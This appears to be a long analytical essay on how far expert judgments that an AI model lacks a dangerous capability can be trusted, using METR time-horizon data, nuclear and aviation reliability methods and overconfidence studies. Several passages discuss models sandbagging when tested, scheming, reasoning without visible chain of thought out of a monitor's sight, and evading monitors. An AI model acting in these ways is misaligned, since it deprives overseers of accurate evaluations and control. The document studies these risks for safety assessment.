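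In AI research, for example, when Meta reported low cybersecurity scores, Glazunov and Brand asked whether the test format was to blame, and they learned a great deal by changing it. But Brewer's account justifies a research programme, where a wrong conclusion wastes some time. A developer who releases a model because a weak search found no dangerous capability may discover the error when someone uses the model in an attack.

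### Distance from the threshold

Experts are more likely to notice a capability when the model has it by a wide margin, and less likely to be wrong in saying the model lacks it when the model falls far short. A model that barely has the capability may show it on only one prompt in fifty.

The AI Security Institute says confidence should fall as results approach a threshold, because testers become less sure that the tests represent the dangerous capability, that the threshold is in the right place, and that the model isn't sandbagging. These doubts also apply to weak models, but hardly matter for them. If a model scores 5 and the threshold is 70, the threshold could be wrong by 30 points without changing the verdict.

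When a model is close to the threshold, the capability is more likely to exist and testers are more likely to miss it. For a model far below the threshold, a reviewer might start with a 2% chance that the capability exists and give the testers a 95% chance of finding it if it does. If they don't find it, the chance that it exists falls to about 0.1%. For a model close to the threshold, the reviewer might start at 50% and give the testers a 50% chance, which leaves a 33% chance that the capability exists after they fail to find it. The expert would say "it cannot do this" in both cases.

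Experts therefore need at least a rough idea of the distance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation estimates it for software work. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

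A model's measured time horizon is quite uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a model with a measured horizon of 10 hours might have a true horizon anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. That range is too wide to rule out a danger that begins at 20 hours, but it is adequate for ruling out one that begins at 1,000.

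An expert cannot tell from a model's horizon which tasks the model can do. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues wrote that the best public agents could generally handle tasks that took people up to 30 minutes but sometimes solved ones that took days or weeks. An expert who places the dangerous task just beyond the model's average ability therefore has little reason to think the model will fail at it.

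The same paper shows how small the margin behind an inability argument can be. One of its sample arguments is that a model cannot scheme, meaning covertly pursue goals its developers did not intend. Balesni and colleagues thought in 2024 that the leading models were "on the verge" of the reasoning this requires, although so far only in a way that people could easily oversee if they tried.

### Feedback from use

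People who use a model every day get many chances to notice what it can do. A programmer who gives it a task finds out within hours whether the code works, and thousands of programmers try far more prompts and tools than a team of testers. If the model could finish a certain kind of project, at least one of them would probably have noticed.

Evidence from use can also show that tests overstate what a model can do in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with OpenAI and Google data on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough, because real research tasks are messier than test tasks and the benchmark figures are extrapolations. Still, the gap suggests that an upper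 bound based on test tasks may be too high for some real work.

Users notice only the abilities they try to use. Ordinary customers rarely test whether a model could help make a biological weapon, so a billion ordinary conversations may provide almost no evidence about it. The people who do try have reasons to keep quiet if they succeed. Feedback from use is therefore much better evidence that a model cannot do some kind of ordinary work than that it cannot help someone cause deliberate harm.

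Experts have to interpret even plentiful feedback. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually full access to internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Asking the people closest to the model helps, but they may still disagree about what they have seen.

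### A limit that follows from how a model works

An expert who understands why a system must fail at a task does not need to search for the capability. The best example for language models is the limit on what a transformer, the design behind most of them, can compute in a single pass.

A transformer processes text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, however hard the question is. This limits how many calculations can build on one another in one pass. Suppose the text describes five cups in a row and a long list of shuffles, and asks for the final order. Computer scientists have proved that, if a standard conjecture about computation is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and ordinary numerical precision cannot solve this in one pass for lists of every length. Someone who knows the proof can state this limit without testing any prompts.

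The limit no longer applies once the model is allowed to write out intermediate steps. It can write down the order of the cups after the first shuffle, read that note, apply the second shuffle, and so on, so each pass handles only one shuffle. With enough written steps, a transformer can in principle carry out any calculation that an ordinary computer can finish in a reasonable time. Leading models now routinely reason in writing before they answer, so the claim "It cannot follow 10,000 shuffles in one pass" may be correct about a model that follows them easily in normal use.

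The proof also does not establish how long a list has to be before a particular model fails, and experts have been wrong about limits of this kind. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports tests from September 2026 in which researchers told an OpenAI model to answer at once, without any written reasoning ("CoT" means "chain of thought"). The model scored 100% on a test that required following up to ten links from one item to the next, compared with 63% for the earlier GPT-5.5. On competition mathematics, the score rose from 39% to 77%. Number puzzles remained hard, with scores of 31% on sudoku and 15% on the similar KenKen.

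The researchers estimated that the model's time horizon without written reasoning was probably 15 to 40 minutes. In an earlier paper, they had predicted that such horizons might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Although they were familiar with this limit, they underestimated how quickly models would improve under it.

When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after mathematics questions, the model's accuracy rose by about 12 points. The numbers contain no reasoning about the problem, but they give the model more positions in the text at which to calculate. The same addition lowered the score on a test of strategic choices, so a tester could not have assumed that it would help.

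This limit matters to developers because, as Balesni and colleagues note, scheming would be much easier to detect if a model could reason only in language that people can read. A developer could then argue that the model cannot plan a complicated attack without writing the plan where a monitor would see it. That argument was stronger when the most thinking a model could do without writing it out was what a person does in a few minutes.

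### When models pass nearly all the tests

Testing can set an upper bound on a model's ability only if it includes tasks that the model fails. If the model passes nearly every task, the results show that its ability extends at least as far as the hardest tasks, and somebody has to judge how much further it goes.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes this problem at METR, where Cotra works. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test included few very long tasks, and the human times for many of them were guessed rather than measured. The upper end of the interval was more than five times the estimate, while the lower end was a little less than half of it. If a regulator had set a threshold of 40 hours, these results could not have ruled out that the model exceeded it, even though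 the best estimate was less than a third of the threshold.

Details of the analysis also matter more when most of the tasks are too easy. METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its published results that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

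In the test of GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning, the upper limit on the model's horizon came from an assumption. The model scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and its results on the 31 that required only short answers set no upper limit. The researchers therefore invented some benchmarks with much longer tasks and assumed that the model would score zero on all of them. The table shows what happens if the first invented benchmark contains two-hour tasks and any others contain longer ones.

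| Invented benchmarks with a score of zero | Median time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no limit |
| 1 | 1.1 hours | 9 minutes to 219 hours |
| 3 | 39 minutes | 9 minutes to 4.9 hours |
| 10 | 21 minutes | 8 minutes to 57 minutes |
| 20 | 16 minutes | 7 minutes to 37 minutes |

The lower end hardly changes, because real tests support it. The upper end falls from no limit to 37 minutes as the researchers assume more failures. One reader objected that the fitted curve did not predict these failures, so the researchers' belief in them had to come from other evidence. The researchers replied that the model already did badly on some short puzzles and that success on very long tasks would be surprising, but they conceded that the method was "not super principled".

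The researchers' assumption is a judgment that the model cannot do something, and it is probably sound for tasks that take people days, given how little a model can do in one pass. But the data don't determine whether to add three invented benchmarks or twenty, and that choice changes the upper end of the confidence interval by a factor of eight. Anyone who used the 37-minute figure in a safety case would therefore be relying on the researchers' opinion, even though it is presented as a confidence interval.

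METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks by writing new ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the results that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and warned that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, whose answers a computer cannot simply check. One required models to design new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

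These failures suggest that models still lacked some of the judgment research requires, even as they improved quickly at programming. This evidence is better than opinion alone, because METR's staff design such tests for a living and would probably recognise a good one. But people now have to decide what counts as a failure, and they might overlook a design that is useful in an unfamiliar way, much as the automatic grader on CORE-Bench rejected valid solutions.

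A run of failures also does not rule out occasional success. If a model produced 20 independent designs and all were useless, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. A company that can generate a thousand designs and check them cheaply might need only a few good ones. Experts could then be right about all 20 designs but wrong to conclude that the model cannot design a useful test.

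### How an inability judgment expires

A judgment that a model cannot do something can become outdated after further training, or with a better scaffold or a larger token budget, because the old tests were not run on the model as people now use it. Sizewell B's regulators had an easier task because the protection software did not change between demands.

The risk can grow quickly even after a very good test. Suppose the expert's negative finding left a 2.4% chance that the model had the dangerous capability, and each month there is a 5% chance that new tools or training will supply it. The probability rises to about 16% after three months and 28% after six. If the weaker finding that left a 15% chance is the starting point, the probability after six months is about 37.5%. The weaker finding initially leaves about six times as much risk, but after six months it leaves only about a third more.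 A developer who wants to rely on the judgment for that long would benefit more from repeating the test than from perfecting the first one.

Judgments about AI in general become outdated as new models appear. In mid-January 2026, according to Cotra, the longest measured time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours. An expert could reasonably have said then that no measured model would succeed half the time at ten-hour tasks. By early March, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours.

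Experts can sometimes estimate roughly when an "it cannot do this" judgment will stop being true, even if they cannot say exactly what models can do now. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% under every variation, while the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Suppose the best model's horizon is an eighth of some threshold and horizons double every four months, the rate that Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart. The model's successors would reach the threshold after three doublings, or 12 months. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the starting point equals about 1.2 doublings, which moves the date by nearly five months either way. If the trend continues, the judgment will stop being true between about 7 and 17 months from now, so a cautious developer would test again within seven months.

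## How much doubt about a bound weakens it

Even a recent bound based on good tests can be wrong, so careful experts state how confident they are in it. Suppose an engineer is 95% confident that a protection system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant designer who enters "1 in 10,000" in the plant's safety calculation ignores the 5% chance that the bound is wrong. Bishop and colleagues derived a formula for the figure the designer can safely enter instead. By this formula, a few per cent of doubt can make even a very strict bound almost useless.

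### The worst case behind a stated confidence

The designer needs the chance that the software will fail the next time the plant calls on it. Nobody knows the software's failure probability, P, so this chance is the average of the values P might have, weighted by how likely the expert thinks each one is. But the expert has stated only one thing about those values:

Prob(P ≤ y) = 1 − x

Here y is the bound and x is the doubt. Many sets of beliefs fit this statement, and a cautious designer assumes the worst of them. The expert gives a probability of 1 − x to values between 0 and y, and the worst of these is y itself. The remaining probability, x, goes to values above y, and the worst of these is 1, which means software that fails every time. The worst case therefore puts all the probability on two points, y and 1, and the average is

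(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

For the engineer's statement, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.050095, or about 1 in 20, although the stated bound was 1 in 10,000. The table gives the worst-case chance for other bounds and confidences.

| Confidence in the bound | Bound of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
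| 95% | 5.95% | 5.10% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 99% | 1.99% | 1.10% | 1.01% | 1.00% |
| 99.9% | 1.10% | 0.20% | 0.11% | 0.10% |

With 95% confidence, a bound 10,000 times stricter lowers the result by less than one percentage point. The formula treats the doubt and the bound in the same way, and the result can never be smaller than either. In practice, the doubt is usually much larger than the bound. An expert who thinks the software probably fails less than once in 10,000 demands needs 99.91% confidence in that bound to treat 1 in 1,000 as a safe figure.

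The assessors at Sizewell B who treated the bound of 1 in 1,000 as certain seem to have been less than certain of it. Even with 99% confidence in a bound of 1 in 100,000, the formula gives only about 1 in 100. Bishop and colleagues call this result disappointing and think it is too conservative to be useful on its own.

The result also applies only to a single demand. In the worst case behind the 5% figure, the software either fails every time or fails once in 10,000 demands, and the first demand shows which. The chance that it handles 100 demands in a row is therefore at least 94%. Bishop and colleagues warn against treating each demand as a separate 5% risk, which would put that chance at 0.6%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) adds that no set of worst-case beliefs is cautious for every question.

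### What failure-free operation adds

One successful demand rules out software that always fails. The worst case is then software that is bad, but not so bad that it would probably have failed already. Bishop and colleagues proved that the worst set of beliefs still has only two points, y and some higher value z, and that z falls as successful demands accumulate. In this method, now called conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor considers every set of beliefs that fits what the expert has stated, updates each one on the evidence, and reports the worst result.

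The table shows the worst-case failure probability when the expert's bound is 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

| Failure-free demands | 90% prior confidence | 95% prior confidence | 99% prior confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10045 | 0.050475 | 0.010495 |
| 1 | 0.026821 | 0.013316 | 0.003011 |
| 10 | 0.004235 | 0.002307 | 0.000852 |
| 50 | 0.001278 | 0.000876 | 0.000573 |
| 1,000 | 0.000539 | 0.000519 | 0.000504 |

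With 99% confidence in the bound, 50 successful demands lower the worst case from 0.010495 to 0.000573, close to the original bound. The bad possibility is now less severe, because it is software that fails about once in 50 demands. It is also less likely, because such software would get through 50 demands only about 36% of the time, which reduces the doubt from 1% to about 0.4%.

However, passing 50 demands is weak evidence by itself. Software that fails once in 100 demands would pass all 50 about 60% of the time. Most of the reassurance from the 0.000573 figure therefore comes from the expert's judgment. If the expert said 99% but should have said 50%, the worst case after 50 demands is about 0.006, roughly ten times higher.

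The worst case also never falls below 0.0005, however long the software runs, because the expert has said nothing about values below that. Bishop and colleagues avoid this limit by letting the expert state a probability that the software has no faults. If that probability is 50% and the expert is still 99% confident in the bound, the worst case after 1,000 demands is 0.000189.

An inability judgment has the same form, because an expert who is 90% sure that a model cannot do a task gives 90% probability to a success rate of exactly zero. In Bishop and colleagues' tables, an expert who is 90% sure that software is perfect, and says nothing else about it, starts with a worst case of 10%. After 1,000 failure-free demands, the worst case falls to 0.000039, or about 1 in 26,000. This is good evidence that a rough negative judgment can be valuable even without a prediction behind it. But for a dangerous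 capability, each "demand" has to be a serious attempt to make the model do the task, so ordinary use does not count.

### Whether the assumptions hold for AI models

The calculation assumes that the demands resemble real use, that whoever checks the results notices every failure, and that the system does not change. Each assumption is harder to defend for an AI model than for a reactor's protection software.

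Even a change of season can make past demands unrepresentative. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has driven in a city without failure in autumn and winter, and ask how strongly this record supports the same car's safety on the same roads in spring and summer. Their assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because it has fewer hazardous conditions. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the car fails less than once in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this only to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would in this example.

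Changes in how people use an AI model can be much larger than this. Users connect it to new tools, and attackers look for requests that testers left out. A long record of ordinary use may provide little evidence about rare conditions, as happened with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) estimates that the machines had given about 100,000 treatments. An overdose required a particular combination of treatment conditions and an intermittent software error.

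Testers can also overestimate how many independent tests they have run. If 1,000 test prompts are variations on 20 tasks, a model that handles one variation will probably handle the others, so the results are much weaker evidence than 1,000 independent ones. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that assuming independence can make reliability claims extremely optimistic, but does not always do so.

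It is hard to notice every failure, even with good records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene. If the car brakes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so analysts have to reconstruct it. Some records show that the monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. Salako and Muhammad found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them conservatively, and they still assumed in their calculations that the analysts had classified each event correctly.

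Suppose the expert's 1% doubt about an AI model is entirely about failures nobody would notice, such as secret misuse. Then 50 apparently clean demands are no evidence against such failures, and the worst case stays at about 0.0107 instead of falling to 0.000573. Sandbagging creates the same problem if a model behaves differently whenever it detects a test.

The assumption of an unchanged system fails whenever a developer releases a new model. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system for future work. Other researchers have allowed for such changes by asking how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one. It is often reasonable to believe this about a software repair. But a new AI model is usually more capable than the last, which makes it worse when the capabilities are dangerous. Its developer may have to start again from the top row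 of the table, with whatever confidence the experts have in the new model.

Starting again would matter less if the developer could quickly rebuild the record. Aircraft makers build theirs in stages, according to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014). At first they need enough confidence only for the small fleet that will fly in, say, the first six months. If nothing goes wrong, that record supports a larger fleet for the next six. An AI developer can similarly release a model to a few users first, and a popular model may handle 1,000 requests within seconds. But serious attempts at misuse are rare and secret, and they may take months. Many AI models have a successor within a year of release, whereas the Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights when that paper appeared.

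### Backup claims

An expert might object that the worst case is absurd, since nobody who is 95% sure of a strict bound thinks that the software will otherwise fail every time. That may be true, but the expert has to say so and give reasons. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, illustrates this with airliners. Suppose 90% of new, properly certified models have an accident on at most 1 flight in 10 million, but the other 10% prove much worse, with an accident on 1 flight in 100. Someone who boards a new model and knows nothing else about it accepts a risk of up to

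90% × 10⁻⁷ + 10% × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

This is 1 in 1,000, about 10,000 times the certified figure. Almost all of it comes from the wrongly certified models, much as most of the risk in Ord and colleagues' example came from the possible flaw.

Strigini recommends adding "backup claims", which are weaker bounds that hold even if the main one fails. An engineer might say that even if the figure of 1 in 10 million is wrong, other facts about the aircraft support 1 in 10,000. Regulators like to see backup claims, and Strigini thinks they are right to, although such claims would be superfluous if the main one were certain. The table shows different backups for an airliner whose assessor is 90% confident in the main claim.

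| What the assessor can say if the main claim is wrong | Worst-case risk on the first flight |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1 in 10 |
| The risk is certainly no more than 1 in 100 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| The risk is certainly no more than 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| The risk is no more than 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence | About 1 in 200 |

The last row shows that high confidence matters more for a backup than a strict bound. Being certain of 1 in 100 is more useful than being 95% sure of 1 in 10,000, unless the assessor has a further claim to fall back on. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, therefore recommend a chain of backup claims. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes a similar "chain of confidence", which combines a firm judgment about 99% of the possibilities with a conservative one about the remaining 1%.

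A backup claim adds one more point on the expert's range of belief. If the engineer who is 99% confident in 0.0005 is also 99.9% confident that the software fails less than once in 100 demands, the worst case before any testing falls from 0.010495 to about 0.0016. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, found the general solution for any number of such points, including when the software has already failed a few times. As the expert states more points, the worst case approaches the answer that a complete set of beliefs would give, so experts who can state only one or two points are left with a higher worst case.

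Backup claims help most when a system is new. Without one, an assessor with 80% confidence in a bound of 1 in 100,000 has to see about 1,000 accident-free demands before they can safely assume even 1 in 10,000. A backup claim lowers the risk the assessor must assume during those demands, but makes little difference after a long safe record. *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) concludes that even a modest backup claim can improve the bounds for early operation. Backup claims therefore suit AI models, which are in use for a short time, much of it early operation.

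For an AI model, the main claim might be that it cannot help with an attack, and the backup claim might be that if it could, safeguards would stop at least 99 attempts in 100. With 90% confidence in the main claim and certainty about the backup, the chance that an attempt succeeds is at most 1 in 1,000. This holds only if the safeguards work that well when the main claim is wrong. If it is wrong because the model is better at deception than its testers thought, the model may also get past a monitor they designed under the same mistaken belief.

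### Putting numbers on an AI inability argument

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate how much confidence part of an AI safety case deserves. They expanded the part of Goemans and colleagues' cyber template that deals with new kinds of attack. In their hypothetical version, the developer promises to take the model offline within seven days of such an attack. That requires three claims to be true: monitoring will detect the attack within one day, staff will revise the safety case within the next five, and the developer will shut the model down within one more. Each claim needs evidence and an assumption that connects the evidence to the claim. Adding the assumption that no time passes between the steps gives the argument seven elements, and it fails if any of them is false.

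Barrett and colleagues combined the seven confidences in two ways. One method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives a lower limit on the overall confidence. The other multiplies the confidences, as if the elements were independent. They made up plausible inputs, including 60% for detection, 90% for the revision and 80% for the shutdown. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so the first method gave a lower limit of zero, while multiplying gave 20%.

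Under either method, each element needed about 99.3% confidence for overall confidence to reach 95%. That is a high bar for a claim such as "the developer will shut the model down within a day", which is a forecast of what executives will do when a shutdown costs them money. A complete safety case has many more elements, and with 50, each would need about 99.9%.

Even 95% overall confidence would not be enough for a serious danger. In Bishop and colleagues' formula, it leaves a worst-case risk of at least 5%, unless the developer has a backup claim or a relevant safe record. Meeting Buhl and colleagues' limit of 1 in 10 million a year would require doubt below 1 in 10 million. No expert could justify that figure by judging the seven elements one at a time.

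The low results come partly from the method. A developer who states an extra assumption gets a lower score than one who leaves it out, even though the more explicit argument is easier to check. The elements also overlap, since the same team and budget may support both the monitoring and the shutdown. Barrett and colleagues point out that separate arguments for the same claim could raise the confidence, but in their example every step has to succeed. The figures show that high confidence in a long chain of claims is hard to justify, but they don't show that the model is dangerous.

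Barrett and colleagues also tried using AI to supply the probabilities. They set up 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as a panel of experts, with roles such as economist and policy analyst, and let them revise their answers over up to five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. They then asked the panel about eight objections to the cyber safety case. It gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of being right, including the objection that developers have reasons not to shut a model down. It gave the eighth, that a model might scheme and resist fine-tuning, a 19% chance.

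When Barrett and colleagues repeated the process ten times, the answers usually varied by only a few percentage points. This makes the method reproducible, which they value, but not necessarily accurate, because 50 copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. Success on general forecasting questions is also weak evidence of skill at judging safety arguments. The objections were to an unfinished template, so Barrett and colleagues expected further work to deal with most of them.

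They concluded that such numbers are better for comparing versions of an argument than for stating how much confidence it deserves. Many safety engineers are more sceptical. In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners viewed numerical confidence methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Some doubted that anyone could reduce varied evidence to a single trustworthy number.

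### Who supplies the doubt

The conservative formula uses the expert's stated doubt as given. It protects the designer from whatever the expert left unsaid, but not from the expert's overconfidence. With a strict bound, if the expert says 99% but should have said 80%, the worst case before any testing is 20% instead of 1%, and the calculation won't show the mistake.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini suggest estimating the doubt from past claims. Regulators could study how often approved safety claims in an industry turned out to be wrong, and by how much. Aviation has useful records for this, including the orders regulators issue when someone finds a dangerous flaw in an aircraft already in service. An engineer with no track record could then use the record of similar claims.

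AI developers have few similar claims from which to estimate an error rate. Suppose a company's staff have judged that ten models lacked a dangerous capability and were right every time. At 95% confidence, this is consistent with an error rate of up to 26%. To show at the same confidence that they are wrong less than 1% of the time, they would need 299 correct judgments in a row. The company would also have to know that each judgment was right, and the absence of a known attack does not establish that. Most of the ten models were probably weaker than the one now being judged, which would have made the earlier judgments easier.

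Without such a record, the regulator has to add its own doubt to the staff's. Suppose the staff say they are 99% confident that a model lacks a capability. The regulator thinks there is an 80% chance that they deserve this confidence, and a 20% chance that their judgment is no better than a coin toss. The regulator's doubt is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50%, or 10.8%. If the staff raise their confidence to 99.99%, the regulator's doubt falls only to about 10%, because nearly all of it is about the staff's judgment. More testing by the same people would do little to reduce it. The regulator would learn more from checking whether their earlier limits held, or could ask for a backup claim that does not depend on their judgment.

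## How often experts' bounds and negative forecasts have held

Checking whether earlier limits held can also help settle whether experts are better at stating limits than exact values. Sceptics point out that a 95% upper bound is itself an estimate of the value that the true figure has only a 5% chance of exceeding. That value lies in the tail of the expert's distribution, where experts have little experience to go on, so an expert who misjudges the middle may misjudge the tail even more.

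A 95% upper bound will nearly always hold more often than a median, which the truth should exceed half the time. A better test is calibration, which for these bounds means that the truth exceeds them about 5% of the time. Suppose the truth exceeds an expert's medians 60% of the time and their 95% bounds 25% of the time. The bounds hold more often than the medians, but they fail five times as often as the expert said they would.

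### Ranges that are too narrow

Psychologists usually study how often people's bounds hold by asking them for ranges. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. People gave a low and a high estimate and were, for example, 80% sure that the answer lay between them. The answers fell inside the ranges much less often than that, mainly because people made their ranges too narrow for how much they knew, sometimes only 40% as wide as necessary.

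If errors follow a bell curve, a 90% range that is only 40% as wide as it should be contains the truth about 49% of the time. This is close to the typical hit rate of about 50% that McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) report for 90% ranges in a paper also called *Overconfidence in interval estimates*.

They also tested whether expertise helps, by asking information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, about both the technology industry and the university. Each group knew one subject much better than the other. On the subject they knew better, people gave ranges with midpoints closer to the truth, which should have made the ranges contain the right answer more often. But they also gave narrower ranges, and the two effects cancelled out. Expertise therefore improved people's estimates without making their limits more reliable, whereas one would expect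 the opposite if limits were easier to get right.

People do not always make their ranges too narrow. *Wide of the Mark* found that people's distributions for chance events with known probabilities were too wide. This suggests that people can leave enough room when they know the process, and that much of the error in narrow ranges comes from what people don't know or leave out, like the source of heat missing from Kelvin's calculation.

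The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern argue that narrow ranges may reflect a reasonable trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. Someone who says a country has between 1 million and 1 billion people is almost certainly right but not very helpful. This may justify narrow ranges in ordinary conversation, but a regulator who takes "95% sure" literally will still underestimate the risk.

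### Upper limits on their own

The true value can fall above or below a range, and a safety case usually depends only on the upper limit. Few of these studies report results for each limit, but Dorst and Mandelkern describe one that asked for the limits separately. Some people gave a single 80% range. Others gave one value they were 90% sure was too low and another they were 90% sure was too high, which should produce the same range. The single ranges contained the true value 39% of the time, and the ranges made from separate limits contained it 57% of the time.

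If the second group's misses were split evenly between the two ends, each 90% limit held about 78% of the time. But the hit rate does not show how many misses fell at each end, so the upper limits could have held anywhere from 57% to 100% of the time. The result favours asking for an upper limit directly, though people were probably still overconfident even then.

The upper limit of a 90% range should hold 95% of the time if misses are split evenly above and below the range. If such ranges hold only half the time, with the same even split, the upper limit fails 25% of the time instead of 5%. In Bishop and colleagues' formula, this raises the worst-case risk before any testing from about 5% to about 25%, even for a very strict bound.

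Errors of this size would also undermine the proposal to act on a 95% upper bound for a model's future test score. In the earlier example, the team predicted a score of 56, with a 5% chance of more than 72. If the danger threshold had been 80, the team would have put the chance of crossing it at less than 1%. But if its range should have been 2.5 times as wide, the chance was about 16%, and the correct upper bound would have been 96.

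### Judging a limit that someone else proposes

*Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) reports that people are better at judging a given range than at producing one. Twenty students gave ranges for the populations of randomly chosen countries, and another 20 estimated the probability that each of these ranges was right. The students who produced the ranges were significantly more overconfident than those who judged them, who overstated the probability by only about 10 percentage points on average. But when the second group later produced their own ranges, they were about as overconfident as the first.

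Hansson and colleagues think this happens because people reason from the few examples they remember. Someone asked about Burma might recall the populations of four other Asian countries. If one of the four has between 25 and 60 million people, the person estimates a 25% chance that Burma does too. Such estimates are rough but nearly right on average. When asked for a range instead, the person uses the spread of the same four populations. A small sample usually has too little spread, and its centre is often in the wrong place. With four examples, a 50% range would contain the true value only about 34% of the time.

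*The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007) develops this explanation, in which people describe their examples accurately but wrongly assume that the examples represent everything else.

The explanation also implies a failure rate for upper limits alone. Suppose an expert has seen three comparable cases and uses the largest as the limit. If the next case is of the same kind, it is equally likely to have any rank among the four, so it exceeds the limit one time in four. The expert would need 19 earlier cases to reduce this to 5%. An AI tester who uses the largest gain from better elicitation in three earlier models as the limit would also be wrong one time in four, and more often if the gains are growing.

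A regulator can avoid some of this overconfidence by naming the threshold and asking "How likely is the model to score above 70?" instead of "What is your 95% upper bound?" This supports Bishop and colleagues' idea of asking only about the limit that matters for the decision. However, the students were answering geography questions, and being 10 percentage points too confident is a serious error for anyone who needs to be more than 99% sure.

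Other ways of asking also help. Haran divided all possible values into intervals and had people give a probability for each, which reduced overconfidence and sometimes removed it. *How To Survey Confidence* cites a study in which experts first named realistic lower and upper limits and then rated their own confidence in them. Ranges equivalent to 80% confidence contained the true value 68.1% of the time, which was better than in earlier studies but still short of 80%.

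Correcting experts' ranges afterwards is less promising. The psychologist Jon Baron, quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), reads the research as showing that no mathematical method will do this consistently. A regulator who widens every range by the same factor will widen some too much and others too little.

### Specialists on their own subjects

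Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies expert judgment, has spent decades testing specialists on questions from their own fields. Each expert on a panel gives three values for each unknown quantity: a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The analysts know or will soon learn the answers to some of the questions, and they use these to measure how well calibrated each expert is.

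*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 49 panels with 530 experts and 580 such questions. About three-quarters of the experts failed a statistical test of calibration that a perfectly calibrated expert would fail about 5% of the time.

The test is fairly lenient. With ten questions, an expert whose 90% ranges missed four times, twice at each end, would still pass. But an expert can also fail when every answer lies inside the ranges, if all the answers fall on the same side of the medians. The failure rate shows that most of the experts tested described their uncertainty badly, but not how often their upper limits were too low.

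Lin and Bier (2008), in *A study of expert overconfidence*, examined about 5,000 of the 90% ranges that Cooke and others had collected. Overconfidence differed significantly between studies, between experts in the same study and between questions, although much of the difference between questions may have been noise. A single correction for overconfidence would therefore be wrong for many experts.

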